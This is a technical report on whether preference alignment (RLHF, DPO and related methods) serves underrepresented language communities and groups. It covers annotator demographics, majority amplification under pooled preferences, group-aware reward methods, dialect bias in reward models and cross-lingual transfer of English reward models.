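# Does preference alignment carry over to underrepresented groups after adaptation on small samples?

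## What is preference alignment, and whose preferences is it built on?

Preference alignment is the stage of training that teaches a language model which answers people want. The stage before it, pretraining, only teaches the model to predict text, so a pretrained model may respond to a request for a story with a list of more story requests. Developers correct this by training the model on many preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one marked as preferred. This makes answers like the preferred ones more likely, both on the prompts in the data and, ideally, on new prompts.

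In the preference datasets that publish details, the judges work mostly in English and either come from a few countries or are language models. An underrepresented group is a language community or population that supplied little of the data. The majority is whoever supplied most of it, regardless of their share of the world's population, so it usually includes Americans but not Indians. Developers who want to serve an underrepresented group usually start with a model already shaped by the majority's preferences and adjust it with tens to a few thousand preference pairs or survey answers from the group, which is called small-sample adaptation.

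### From comparisons to behaviour

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known version of preference alignment, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them on some 13,000 prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model that can score any answer. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model on 31,000 further prompts, using the reward model to score each attempt.

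Getting from rankings to scores takes an assumption about how choices reflect quality. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, and r is a hidden score for how good an answer is. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between the scores into a probability. Equal scores give a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. To fit a reward model, developers look for the function r that makes the following loss as small as possible on average over the data:

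L(r) = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

The preferred answer is y_w and the rejected one is y_l. The loss is large when r scores y_l above y_w. Neither formula has a variable for the person judging, so r gives each answer a single score that averages over people who disagree.

With a reward model in hand, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the language model to

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

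π is the language model in training, and π(y|x) is the probability that it answers prompt x with y. E is the average over prompts and the model's own answers. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model that training starts from, normally the SFT model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from, and because the language model could otherwise collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

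Rafailov and colleagues also showed that the reward model is dispensable. The objective above has an exact solution:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this equation for r and putting the result into the Bradley-Terry formula removes Z(x), because it is the same for both answers to a prompt. What remains is a loss on the language model itself, the one that direct preference optimization (DPO) minimises:

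L(π) = −log σ( β log[ π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

Each ratio is the probability the trained model gives an answer divided by the probability the reference model gives it. The loss falls as the preferred answer's ratio rises relative to the rejected answer's. DPO thus has the same aim as RLHF but doesn't need reinforcement learning. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, classifies both as "preference fine-tuning" and notes that people often use "RLHF" loosely for the whole family of methods.

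Small-sample adaptation uses the same formulas, but the reference model typically already reflects the majority's preferences. Suppose this model gives the majority's favourite answer a hundred times as often as the answer the new group favours. Under the exact solution, the adapted model gives both equally often only if the group's answer has a reward advantage of β · log 100, or 4.6β. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this means the group must favour its own answer in 61% of judgements if β is 0.1, and in 99% if β is 1. A strong penalty therefore preserves the old model's biases along with its useful behaviour. Real training on a few hundred pairs stops well short of the exact solution, so these percentages illustrate only the direction of the effect.

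### Who does the judging

Four human preference datasets have enough published information about their annotators for a comparison. One comes from OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT, and another from Anthropic's annotators for its early assistant. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose about their data, summarises the profile of Anthropic's annotators. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) was designed to widen participation. For it, 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers. The most recent dataset, NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025), drew on more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions.

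| Collection | Where annotators live | White annotators | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 22% Philippines, 22% Bangladesh, 17% US | 32% | over 96% English |
| Anthropic's early assistant | 100% US | 68% | English |
| PRISM | 26% US, 23% UK | 65% | 99% English |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, General part | 57% US, 17% UK, 11% Canada | not published | English |

The InstructGPT row differs from the others, and it is a reason not to read too much into demographics. It is also based on only 19 contractors who answered a survey. Many of these annotators lived in Asia, but they judged English answers to prompts from OpenAI's customers, following instructions written by OpenAI's researchers, and OpenAI had selected them partly for agreeing with those researchers. Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as alignment to a particular set of labellers, researchers and customers, and do not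 claim that these are the right people to ask.

PRISM is the most diverse of the four by design, but it is still imbalanced. The US and UK account for 42.0% of participants by country of birth and 48.4% by residence, partly because Kirk and colleagues wanted census-matched samples and could get them only for those two countries. The white share is 64.6% in their own tables. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) has 892 white raters out of 1,303, or 68.5%, which may be why other papers write "over 65%". Coverage of the 75 countries is also thin in places. Nineteen participants were born in Nigeria, nine in India, four in China and three in Indonesia, and no participant lived in any of those countries. Of the 50 people from the Middle East, 47 were born in Israel.

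HelpSteer3-Preference draws on a less global group of annotators for general conversation than for programming. Egypt and India together supply over a third of the annotators for programming tasks, where they judge whether code works and reads well. For general conversation, where judgements depend more on taste and values, 85% come from the US, the UK and Canada. A fifth of the data is multilingual and comes from annotators fluent in the languages concerned, but it covers 13 widely used languages, none of them native to Africa or South Asia. Indonesian, the smallest, has about 170 examples. Wang and colleagues also kept only the three most similar judgements of each example and dropped the example if even those differed widely, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something. This filtering makes the data cleaner but also removes some of the cases in which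 a minority of annotators saw things differently.

For many recent models, the preference judgements do not come from people. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of fully open models, describes preference data for the chat model that combines pairs judged by a GPT model with pairs labelled by a simple rule. According to *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026), the rule pairs an answer from a strong model with one from a much smaller model and marks the strong model's answer as preferred. For Tulu 3, an earlier open model, GPT-4o rated all the answers. Parikh tested whether Tulu also picked up GPT-4o's preferences between brands. Where GPT-4o recommends a different brand from the one Tulu's base model favours, training on the preference data with DPO moved Tulu's choice towards GPT-4o's brand by 8 points (90% interval 2 to 14), although the data contains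 almost no brands. Choosing a brand of running shoes is very different from answering questions about religion or family duty, and Parikh had to query a later version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the data. Still, the result suggests that the choice of judge can matter even on subjects that the preference data barely covers.

There is little to report about the leading closed models. *Decoding Alignment* finds that Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 mention that data work platforms engage and manage the workers, but give no breakdown of who the workers are.

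Kirk and colleagues tested, without training any models, whether it matters who judges if most people like similar answers. They repeatedly drew 100 people from their US sample, let the group pick its favourite among the 21 models, and checked how well that model suited everyone else. When all 100 were white, the chosen model suited the US sample as a whole at least as well as one picked by a representative group of 100. But it suited non-white participants worse, which the overall average alone would not show.

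### Two ways of being underrepresented

Low-resource languages have little text or labelled data, so a model may write them badly, whatever opinions it expresses. Large sets of preference comparisons exist for only a handful of languages. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (Lin, Son and colleagues, 2026) addresses this shortage by studying adaptation with as few as 100 preference pairs in the target language.

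A group can also be underrepresented among the annotators even if it speaks the majority's language, and more text in that language would not supply its missing judgements. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate answers from one shared pool, so that differences in topic could not explain differences in rating. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than white participants did. Models tuned on one group's ratings also behaved differently from models tuned on another's, by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points.

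Groups with few participants in a preference dataset often have little data in their language too, but some groups in PRISM have only one of these shortages. PRISM has 61 participants living in Israel, a respectable number for a small country, who wrote almost entirely in English, so the dataset includes Israelis' preferences but almost no Hebrew. Indians who use English have plenty of data in their language, but only nine participants were born in India. Yoruba speakers in Nigeria are short of both participants and data in their language.

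Translation is the obvious remedy for a language with little data. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), which presents a Hebrew model, discarded every preference pair that was not in English, sampled 150,000 of the rest and used its own base model to translate them, for a final mixture of half English and half Hebrew. It added a few thousand synthetic pairs to correct particular faults, such as switching language after reading a long search result. These steps plausibly help the model to be useful in Hebrew.

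Translating preference data into Hebrew changes the wording of the prompt x, the preferred answer y_w and the rejected answer y_l, but not the label that decides which answer is y_w. The reward model therefore learns the original judges' English ranking in Hebrew, on questions that English-language users thought to ask, rather than what Hebrew speakers prefer. Only native preference data, meaning preferences that members of the group give on prompts and answers suited to them, can change the ranking. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found this pattern in regional models, which were often "fluent but foreign": they had learned the local language but still reflected American values. Community Alignment, the dataset behind *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), is one attempt to collect preferences more widely.

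### Transfer, residual bias and forgetting

An adapted model can improve for a group in one respect and get worse in another, so each outcome needs its own test.

Transfer means that a behaviour learned from the majority's preferences also appears in the target language or group. It is zero-shot if training included no preference data from the target. Showing transfer requires comparing the model before and after preference training, on the target's own prompts, because pretraining may already have supplied the behaviour. InstructGPT gave an early hint of transfer when it was asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog and wrote one, while GPT-3 produced more writing prompts. But Ouyang and colleagues picked the example by hand, did not measure how often this happened, and noticed that InstructGPT often replied in English to requests in other languages. Testing transfer after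 small-sample adaptation also requires training an aligned model and an unaligned one on the same few hundred pairs. Any advantage the aligned model then has is what carried over.

The choice of judge also matters. Many studies report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. When the judge is a language model, a high win rate shows agreement with that model, whose preferences may be the majority's. Human judges may also be unrepresentative. OpenAI's reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training data almost as well as those of contractors inside it (69.6% against 72.4%). Because all of these contractors belonged to the same small team, the result shows transfer to new individuals but provides little evidence about new populations.

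Residual bias is a majority preference that the model still shows after adaptation. Agarwal and colleagues offer a way to look for it. They put 900 everyday dilemmas to a model, have a judge model score the answers from 1 to 7 on nine cultural dimensions, and take the average distance from a country's scores in GLOBE, a survey of middle managers in 62 societies. This measures how far the model is from the country's managers, but not in which direction. Suppose a country scores 5 on some dimension and the majority scores 3. Adapted models at 4 and 6 have the same error, but only the model at 4 still leans towards the majority. To show residual bias convincingly, a study must also compare the model with the majority and allow for disagreement within the group, which can be wide. In the study by Ali and colleagues, agreement on toxicity within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect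 agreement and 0 is chance.

Forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities or safety behaviour during further training. Researchers can test for it by running the same evaluation before and after that training, on a task the model could already do. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF lowered GPT-3's scores in reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, and called the loss an "alignment tax". Raising β, the weight of the KL penalty, never fully restored the reading comprehension scores. Mixing some of the original pretraining text into the training worked better.

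Some apparent forgetting is an intended effect of adaptation. If a model tuned to Indian preferences wins fewer comparisons judged by Americans, it may have lost some ability, or it may have stopped favouring American tastes. This ambiguity rarely affects arithmetic or translation scores, but it does affect ratings of refusals and tone, so a before-and-after comparison of these has to include ratings from the group the model was adapted for.

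## Why does training on pooled preferences favour the majority?

Developers usually train on preference pairs pooled from all their annotators, without identifying who made each choice. Where annotators disagree, this favours the larger group at two steps. The reward model averages their preferences into one score that is higher for the majority's preferred response, and training the language model against that score can make it give that response almost every time.

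### How a 74% preference becomes a 99.5% answer

Take a single prompt with two possible answers, A and B. Of the annotators, 80% prefer A and 20% prefer B, and everyone picks their preferred answer with probability 0.9. A therefore wins this share of the pooled comparisons:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap that best fits these comparisons is r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. A reward model trained on the majority alone would learn a gap of 2.20, and one trained on the minority alone would learn −2.20. The pooled gap differs from the majority's by about 1.2 and from the minority's by about 3.2, and it ranks the minority's favourite second. More data from the same mix of people would not help, because 1.05 is the best fit to that mix.

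Putting this gap into the exact solution of the RLHF objective gives the odds that the trained model answers A:

π(A)/π(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × (0.74/0.26)^(1/β)

If the reference model gives both answers equal probability and β is 1, the trained model picks A 74% of the time, just as the pooled annotators did. If β is 0.2, the odds of A rise from 2.85 to 2.85⁵, or about 187, and the model picks A about 99.5% of the time. The minority's answer, which won 26% of the comparisons, then appears roughly once in 190 responses. DPO skips the reward model but has the same exact solution, so the result is the same.

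The amplification happens because A always scores higher than B, so any probability on B lowers the average reward. Only the KL penalty keeps some probability on B, and a small β makes that penalty weak. Xiao, Li and colleagues point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) that without the penalty, a 51% to 49% split is enough for the model to give the majority's answer every time, even if the reward model represents everyone's preferences perfectly. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell report in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, an 80/20 split in preferences becomes a 99.9999% probability of the majority's answer. Real training usually stops short of this limit, but as Xiao and colleagues note, the model is still partway to a biased target.

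Raising β to 1 fixes the problem only if the reference model is neutral. If it already gives A twice as often as B, the trained model picks A 85% of the time. In small-sample adaptation, the reference model usually does favour the majority. If the new data also mixes majority and minority preferences, a low β amplifies the majority preference in that data, while a high β preserves the reference model's existing bias towards the majority.

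Slocum and colleagues trace this dilemma to the KL penalty controlling both how close the model stays to the reference model and how varied its answers are. They weight the two separately, with α for variety and β for closeness, so the trained model's probabilities become proportional to π_ref^(β/α) · p^(1/α), where p is the share of people preferring an answer. With α at 1 and β near zero, the model in the example would pick A 74% of the time regardless of the reference model's probabilities. But when they fine-tuned Mistral-7B this way, the best results came from settings between the standard one and full proportionality, because quality fell as α rose. Xiao and colleagues add a similar variety term, which cut the mismatch between the trained model and the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

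Proportional answers still serve the minority poorly, because a user who prefers B would get it in about a quarter of responses, at random. Serving that user well requires knowing that there are two groups.

### Separate rewards for separate groups

*MaxMin-RLHF*, by Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), was an early attempt to keep the groups apart. It begins with what its authors call an impossibility result for a single reward model. Let φ* be the parameters of the pooled reward model and φ_u* those of a reward model fitted to group u alone. Then

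‖φ* − φ_u*‖ ≥ ε (1 − η(u)) / 4D

Here η(u) is the group's share of the data, ε measures how much its preferences differ from everyone else's, and D bounds the size of the features that the reward model uses. The factor 1 − η(u) is 0.8 for a group with 20% of the data and 0.2 for one with 80%, so if the two are equally distinctive, the guaranteed minimum error is four times as large for the minority. A second theorem extends the result to the trained language model, where the bound also grows as β shrinks. "Impossibility" here means that the error for a distinctive group cannot be zero, even with unlimited data, though it may be small.

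The proposed remedy has two stages. The first learns several reward models without using group labels. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that best explains their choices, retrains each reward model on the annotators assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The second stage trains a single language model to do better for whichever group is worst off. At each step, it finds the group whose reward model gives the current answers the lowest average score and updates the language model to raise that score.

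In a first test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated preferences favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Training on a single reward model produced positive but long-winded reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy test, because a review can easily be both, and neither group objected to what the other wanted. A larger test used Tulu2-7B and pairs of groups with different tastes, all simulated by GPT-4. The table shows the results for one pair. Reward accuracy is how often the single reward model matched a group's choices. The win rate compares each trained model with the original Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 as judge.

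| Majority to minority annotators | Reward accuracy, majority | Reward accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

Most of the drop in the reward model's accuracy for the minority occurs by the time the majority is twice the minority's size. Accuracy falls by 22 points between 1:1 and 2:1, and by only 7 more between 2:1 and 10:1. In all three unbalanced mixtures the minority's win rate is below 50%, so on this measure the minority would have been better off with the original model. The win rates come from only 50 test prompts, so the differences among those three rows mean little.

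MaxMin-RLHF did best for the minority, but it appears to have learned its reward models from evenly divided annotators. The fair comparison is therefore with the 1:1 row, where it gained 8 points for one group and 1.5 for the other. A minority is harder to find when it has few annotators, a case examined in later work on SharedRep-RLHF. The worst-off rule is also a value judgement that people can dispute. In the A and B example, the rule would give each answer half the time, even if only 2% of people preferred B.

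Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) tested the separation step on its own in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*. They simulated 60 raters who made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. A third of the raters preferred concise answers, a third detailed ones and a third technical ones, and each followed their group's preference 80% to 85% of the time. Their method, PA-RLHF, sorts the feedback into three clusters using numerical representations of the text and fits a small reward model to each. Accuracy on held-out raters rose from 46.9% with one pooled reward model to 67.9% with PA-RLHF, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

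| Group, as labelled in the study | One pooled reward model | PA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| "Majority" | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| First "minority" | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Second "minority" | 40.3% | 73.1% |

The group labels are puzzling because all three groups had 20 raters, so the "majority" did not benefit from having more raters. Perhaps its taste was easier for the simple reward model to represent, or overlapped more with the tastes of the other two groups. The pooled model was also worse than a coin toss overall, which makes it an easy baseline to beat, and Gopinadh and colleagues did not go on to train a language model. The study is decent evidence that pooling incompatible tastes can ruin a small reward model, but it provides little evidence about the effect of group size.

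A method that Apple researchers published in March 2026 changes the reinforcement learning step instead. Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which "group" means a batch of answers to one prompt, not a group of people. GRPO scores each answer in the batch, subtracts the batch average and divides by the batch's standard deviation. The result decides how strongly training encourages or discourages the answer. The modified version, P-GRPO, comes from Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*. It uses the running average and standard deviation for the user's preference group:

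advantage = (R − μ_p) / σ_p

R is the answer's reward, and μ_p and σ_p are the mean and standard deviation of all rewards seen so far for preference group p. Suppose answers for a hard-to-please group earn 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a new batch has two answers at 0.45 and two at 0.50. GRPO gives the first two an advantage of −1 and the other two +1, so it discourages the first two. P-GRPO gives them +1.5 and +2 respectively, because all four earn more than the group's average.

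The main test used Qwen3-8B and the MovieLens dataset to predict the next film a person would watch, with users clustered by profile. P-GRPO raised accuracy from 71.9% to 75.7% and narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served clusters from 12.5 points to 11.3. Variational Preference Learning, a rival method that infers each user's preferences as a hidden variable, was almost as accurate at 75.3% but widened the gap to 23.2 points, so a better average can coincide with worse results for some users. A simpler variant, which normalised rewards by cluster within each batch, reached 73.7% with a gap of 11.2 points. P-GRPO therefore mainly improved accuracy and made results only slightly more equal.

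P-GRPO also did better than GRPO at writing reviews and describing music to match a user's taste, by most measures of overlap with reference texts. A judge model preferred P-GRPO's output for every cluster in the two datasets it examined. These clusters group people by taste, or in one case by the star rating they gave, so none of the results concerns nationality or ethnicity. The model also receives information about the user, where available, and can answer different people differently. This avoids the conflict in the A and B example if the developer knows which group a user belongs to.

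*PAFO* (2026) separates the groups in another way, which is close to small-sample adaptation. It treats a reward model trained on mixed data as the majority's model, then continues training it on the minority's data to get a second, specialised model.

### What released models show

The evidence from models in actual use is more mixed. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared nine models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families at different stages of training. It measured effects on English dialects, other languages and national opinions separately, and the results differed across the three.

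In the dialect test, the models read transcripts of a word-guessing game played by speakers of American, Indian and Nigerian English and had to name the secret word. The base models did about equally badly on all three dialects, with accuracy near 5% for Llama and 8% for Mistral. All significant changes after alignment were improvements, but the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1. Most of this growth came from supervised fine-tuning. In one Mistral model, that step added 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian and 15.2 for Indian, and preference training afterwards changed little. Pooled preferences therefore explain at most a small part of the gap. Some of the gap may also have been hidden before alignment, because a model that fails nearly every question has little room to show differences between dialects.

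Results across languages were better, with reading comprehension improving in most of the nine languages tested and never falling significantly, although the developers were aiming for English assistants. Question answering improved in most languages for two of the four chat models, Tülu and Starling, but fell significantly in six of the nine for a third, Zephyr. Ryan and colleagues attribute the difference to stray non-English examples in the fine-tuning data, which made up 13.1% of Tülu's examples but only about 0.1% of Zephyr's. Results in Bengali, which had only 71 examples in Tülu's data and none in Zephyr's, got worse in all four chat models.

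The opinion results look most like what pooling would predict. The researchers compared each model's spread of answers to 245 survey questions with the spread in each of seven countries. Llama 2 was 2.5 points closer to Nigerians than to Americans before training, but Llama 2 Chat was 3.5 points closer to Americans. The model's lean towards the US over Jordan grew from 0.3 points to 4.5, and over China from 1.4 to 3.1. The other models moved the same way, while agreement with Germany and Australia relative to the US did not change significantly. However, three of the four chat models learned from GPT-4's judgements rather than people's, and the comparison includes the effects of supervised fine-tuning, so a majority among human annotators is only one possible cause.

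The same study found a case where a language model did not adopt its reward model's bias. The researchers had Starling's reward model score 181 countries as answers to 554 questions, such as which country has the best flag. For the 21 countries that Gallup had asked Americans to rate, the reward model's ranking closely matched the Americans' ranking, with a correlation of 0.93 for the 2017 poll and 0.85 for 2023. But the language model trained on this reward model kept a ranking close to its base model's. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the training prompts rarely raised such questions, so the bias was never rewarded. Parikh's result on brands suggests the opposite, so how far preferences spread beyond the training prompts remains unsettled.

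### Two studies of African American English

Speakers of African American English can be underrepresented in preference data even when much of the data comes from Americans. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used validated grammar and spelling rules to convert 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, into African American English. All 17 reward models they tested were less accurate at picking the preferred answer after the conversion. Accuracy fell by 4 points on average, and the drop was significant for 12 of the models. One reward model scored a refusal higher when a standard English prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, but scored an answer that gave out a PIN higher when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

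All 17 reward models also scored standard English replies above African American English ones, even when the prompt was in African American English. Training on such scores would push a language model to answer in the standard dialect. It is less clear whether this goes against the speakers' wishes, because Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot using their dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one using standard English. The converted text may also explain part of the difference in scores. Validators rated the spelling rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, and on 2,365 pairs with human-written text, six reward models scored standard English significantly higher, nine scored African American English significantly higher and two showed no significant difference.

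Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found a similarly unstable pattern. Yang gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems, with the same correct answers, in standard English and African American English. Eight models scored the two dialects significantly differently, but the direction of the gap depended on the task. On average, algorithm problems scored higher in standard English, while logic and planning problems scored higher in African American English. The effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation. Among the reward models from the Allen Institute for AI, the version built on base Llama 8B scored standard English 0.41 higher on average. Instruction tuning reversed this gap, and the tuned version scored African American English 0.19 higher.

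This gap may not affect what a language model learns, because Yang's test changes the dialect of the prompt, while a reward model learns only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt changes neither the Bradley-Terry loss nor the exact solution, where Z(x) absorbs it. A reward model could therefore score all answers to prompts in one dialect lower and still train the same language model. The tests by Mire and colleagues that compare two answers to one prompt bear more directly on what a language model would learn.

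Other results in *The Dialect Tax* are harder to dismiss. Language models' accuracy on the reasoning problems was 3.09 percentage points lower when the problems were in African American English. Base models were already worse at predicting that text, so part of the disadvantage comes from pretraining. Yang trained no models, so could not measure how much each training stage contributes.

### When is a minority label just a mistake?

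The argument so far assumes that people who choose B prefer it. If they chose it because they were tired or misread the task, amplifying the majority is useful because it cancels out individual mistakes. Slocum and colleagues make this point about an Anthropic dataset in which raters disagree 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement is thought to be random noise.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, build a method on this idea for image generators. They accept that minority labels include valid niche tastes as well as errors, but give both less weight in training. To show that such labels do harm, they reversed 20% of the labels at random, which removed about half the benefit of DPO on one quality measure. Random reversals resemble careless mistakes much more than they resemble the labels of a group that consistently wants something else. The method also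 flags labels that the model keeps predicting wrongly, which would include those of a consistent minority. *PLC-DPO* (2026) applies the approach to text, estimating how likely each label is to be a mistake and correcting the suspicious ones.

It seems wrong to treat disagreement in preference data as noise in general. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets with at least three judgements per pair. Annotators clearly disagreed on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. In a hand-checked sample, over 75% of disagreements involved things like length, complexity or a vague prompt, where both choices were reasonable. The scores from standard reward models barely reflected this disagreement. One model trained on majority votes put the winning answer 1.57 points ahead when annotators agreed and 1.22 points ahead when they did not. The disagreements are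 mostly differences of individual taste, though, and need not match differences in nationality or any other group membership.

A single round of votes often cannot show which kind of disagreement it contains. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate speech labels, acknowledges that with three annotators per post, a 2–1 split could reflect a real difference in standards or one person's misreading. Asking the same people again would help, as the A and B example shows. A second population without any groups, in which everyone picks A 74% of the time, would produce the same pooled data and the same reward gap. In both populations, two randomly chosen people agree 62% of the time. But when people are asked again after they have forgotten their first answer, they repeat it 82% of the time in the two-group population and 62% of the time in the population without groups.

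Few preference datasets include such a retest. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and made the same choice in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. When the first preference had been slight, they did so 58.6% of the time, not far above chance. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that slight preferences are very noisy.

Annotators can disagree consistently without holding different values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes one annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would give consistent answers on a retest, but clearer instructions might end the disagreement. The paper recommends also checking whether choices survive a change in wording or in the order of the answers, and whether different groups read the criteria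 the same way. When Ghafouri and colleagues discarded inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, so those annotators had been shifting the results in a particular direction.

A disagreement counts as a group's preference only if it also follows group membership. If it does, a reward model trained on some members should predict other members' choices on new prompts better than a pooled model does. In a related check, Wang, Peters and colleagues assigned users to clusters at random, and the benefit of P-GRPO disappeared. A project that collects a few hundred pairs from a new group can also run a retest, since about 100 repeated judgements would usually be enough to distinguish 82% self-agreement from 62%.

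## Does training on English preferences improve answers in other languages?

Some languages have no preference data because nobody has asked their speakers which answers they prefer. Developers usually rely on zero-shot transfer for these languages, hoping that training on English preferences will also improve a model's answers in, say, Turkish. If the model already knows the language, this mostly works for general answer quality, meaning helpfulness, following instructions and summarising well. It is much less clear whether Turkish speakers would themselves choose the same answers, because few studies ask speakers of the target language, and fewer still use questions those speakers wrote.

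### Two routes from English to another language

One route is to train a reward model on English preferences, then use it to score answers that a language model writes in Turkish. Developers can use the scores to run reinforcement learning, build preference pairs for DPO, or pick the best of several answers (best-of-n). The other route is to train a multilingual language model on English preference pairs, then prompt it in Turkish. In this case, the model sees no Turkish during preference training.

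Both routes depend on pretraining in many languages, which tends to give a sentence and its translation similar internal representations. A reward model typically computes its score as r(x, y) = w · h(x, y), where h is a list of numbers representing the prompt and answer, and w is a set of weights learned from the preference data. If translating a text into Turkish shifts its representation by a constant c, every Turkish answer's score changes by w · c. As with the dialect scores discussed earlier, this leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, even if the reward model scores all Turkish text too low. Real representations don't match this closely, especially for languages that are rare in the pretraining data. But transfer only requires preserving the ranking within each language, which is easier than keeping scores comparable across languages.

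### The experiments of 2024

In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model for each of six languages (English, German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese) on human ratings of summaries, then used each model to improve summaries in the other five. They also tested chat in English, Spanish and Russian. For some language pairs, native or advanced speakers compared the aligned model's answers with the SFT model's on 100 to 250 examples per pair. In the best cases, these speakers preferred the aligned model more than 70% of the time.

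A reward model trained on human ratings in another language sometimes worked better than one trained on ratings in the target language. English was most often the best source, but neither language family nor the amount of data predicted which language pairs would work well. For example, with reinforcement learning, the Vietnamese reward model improved English summaries the most, even though it was hardly better than guessing the more common rating when tested on Vietnamese.

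Some of what these weak reward models transfer may be a general preference for fuller answers, though length cannot explain all of it. In the chat experiments, the models were sometimes less accurate than a rule based only on which answer was longer. Their choices matched that rule's on 72.6% of examples, compared with the 56.6% expected from their accuracy alone.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) made a more controlled comparison in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*. They machine-translated 86,000 English preference pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, then trained a separate reward model on each version, including the English one, starting from two models with 3 billion parameters. On a translated benchmark, the English reward model had higher average accuracy than the model trained on translated pairs in all eight comparisons, by 2.6 to 6.0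 points.

This advantage came mostly from reasoning tasks, such as mathematics and code. On average across the eight comparisons, the English reward model was 11.7 points better at reasoning and 1.9 points better at difficult chat, but no better at ordinary chat. In the two Chinese comparisons, it was 14.0 and 11.1 points worse at ordinary chat. So the result is good evidence that English data can train a reward model to recognise correct answers in other languages, but weaker evidence about conversation, where taste matters more.

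Hong and colleagues also used the reward models to label answers for training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO. In all four languages, the English reward model's labels worked at least as well as those from the target-language reward model. The English model's labels raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo most in Spanish, by 9.3 points.

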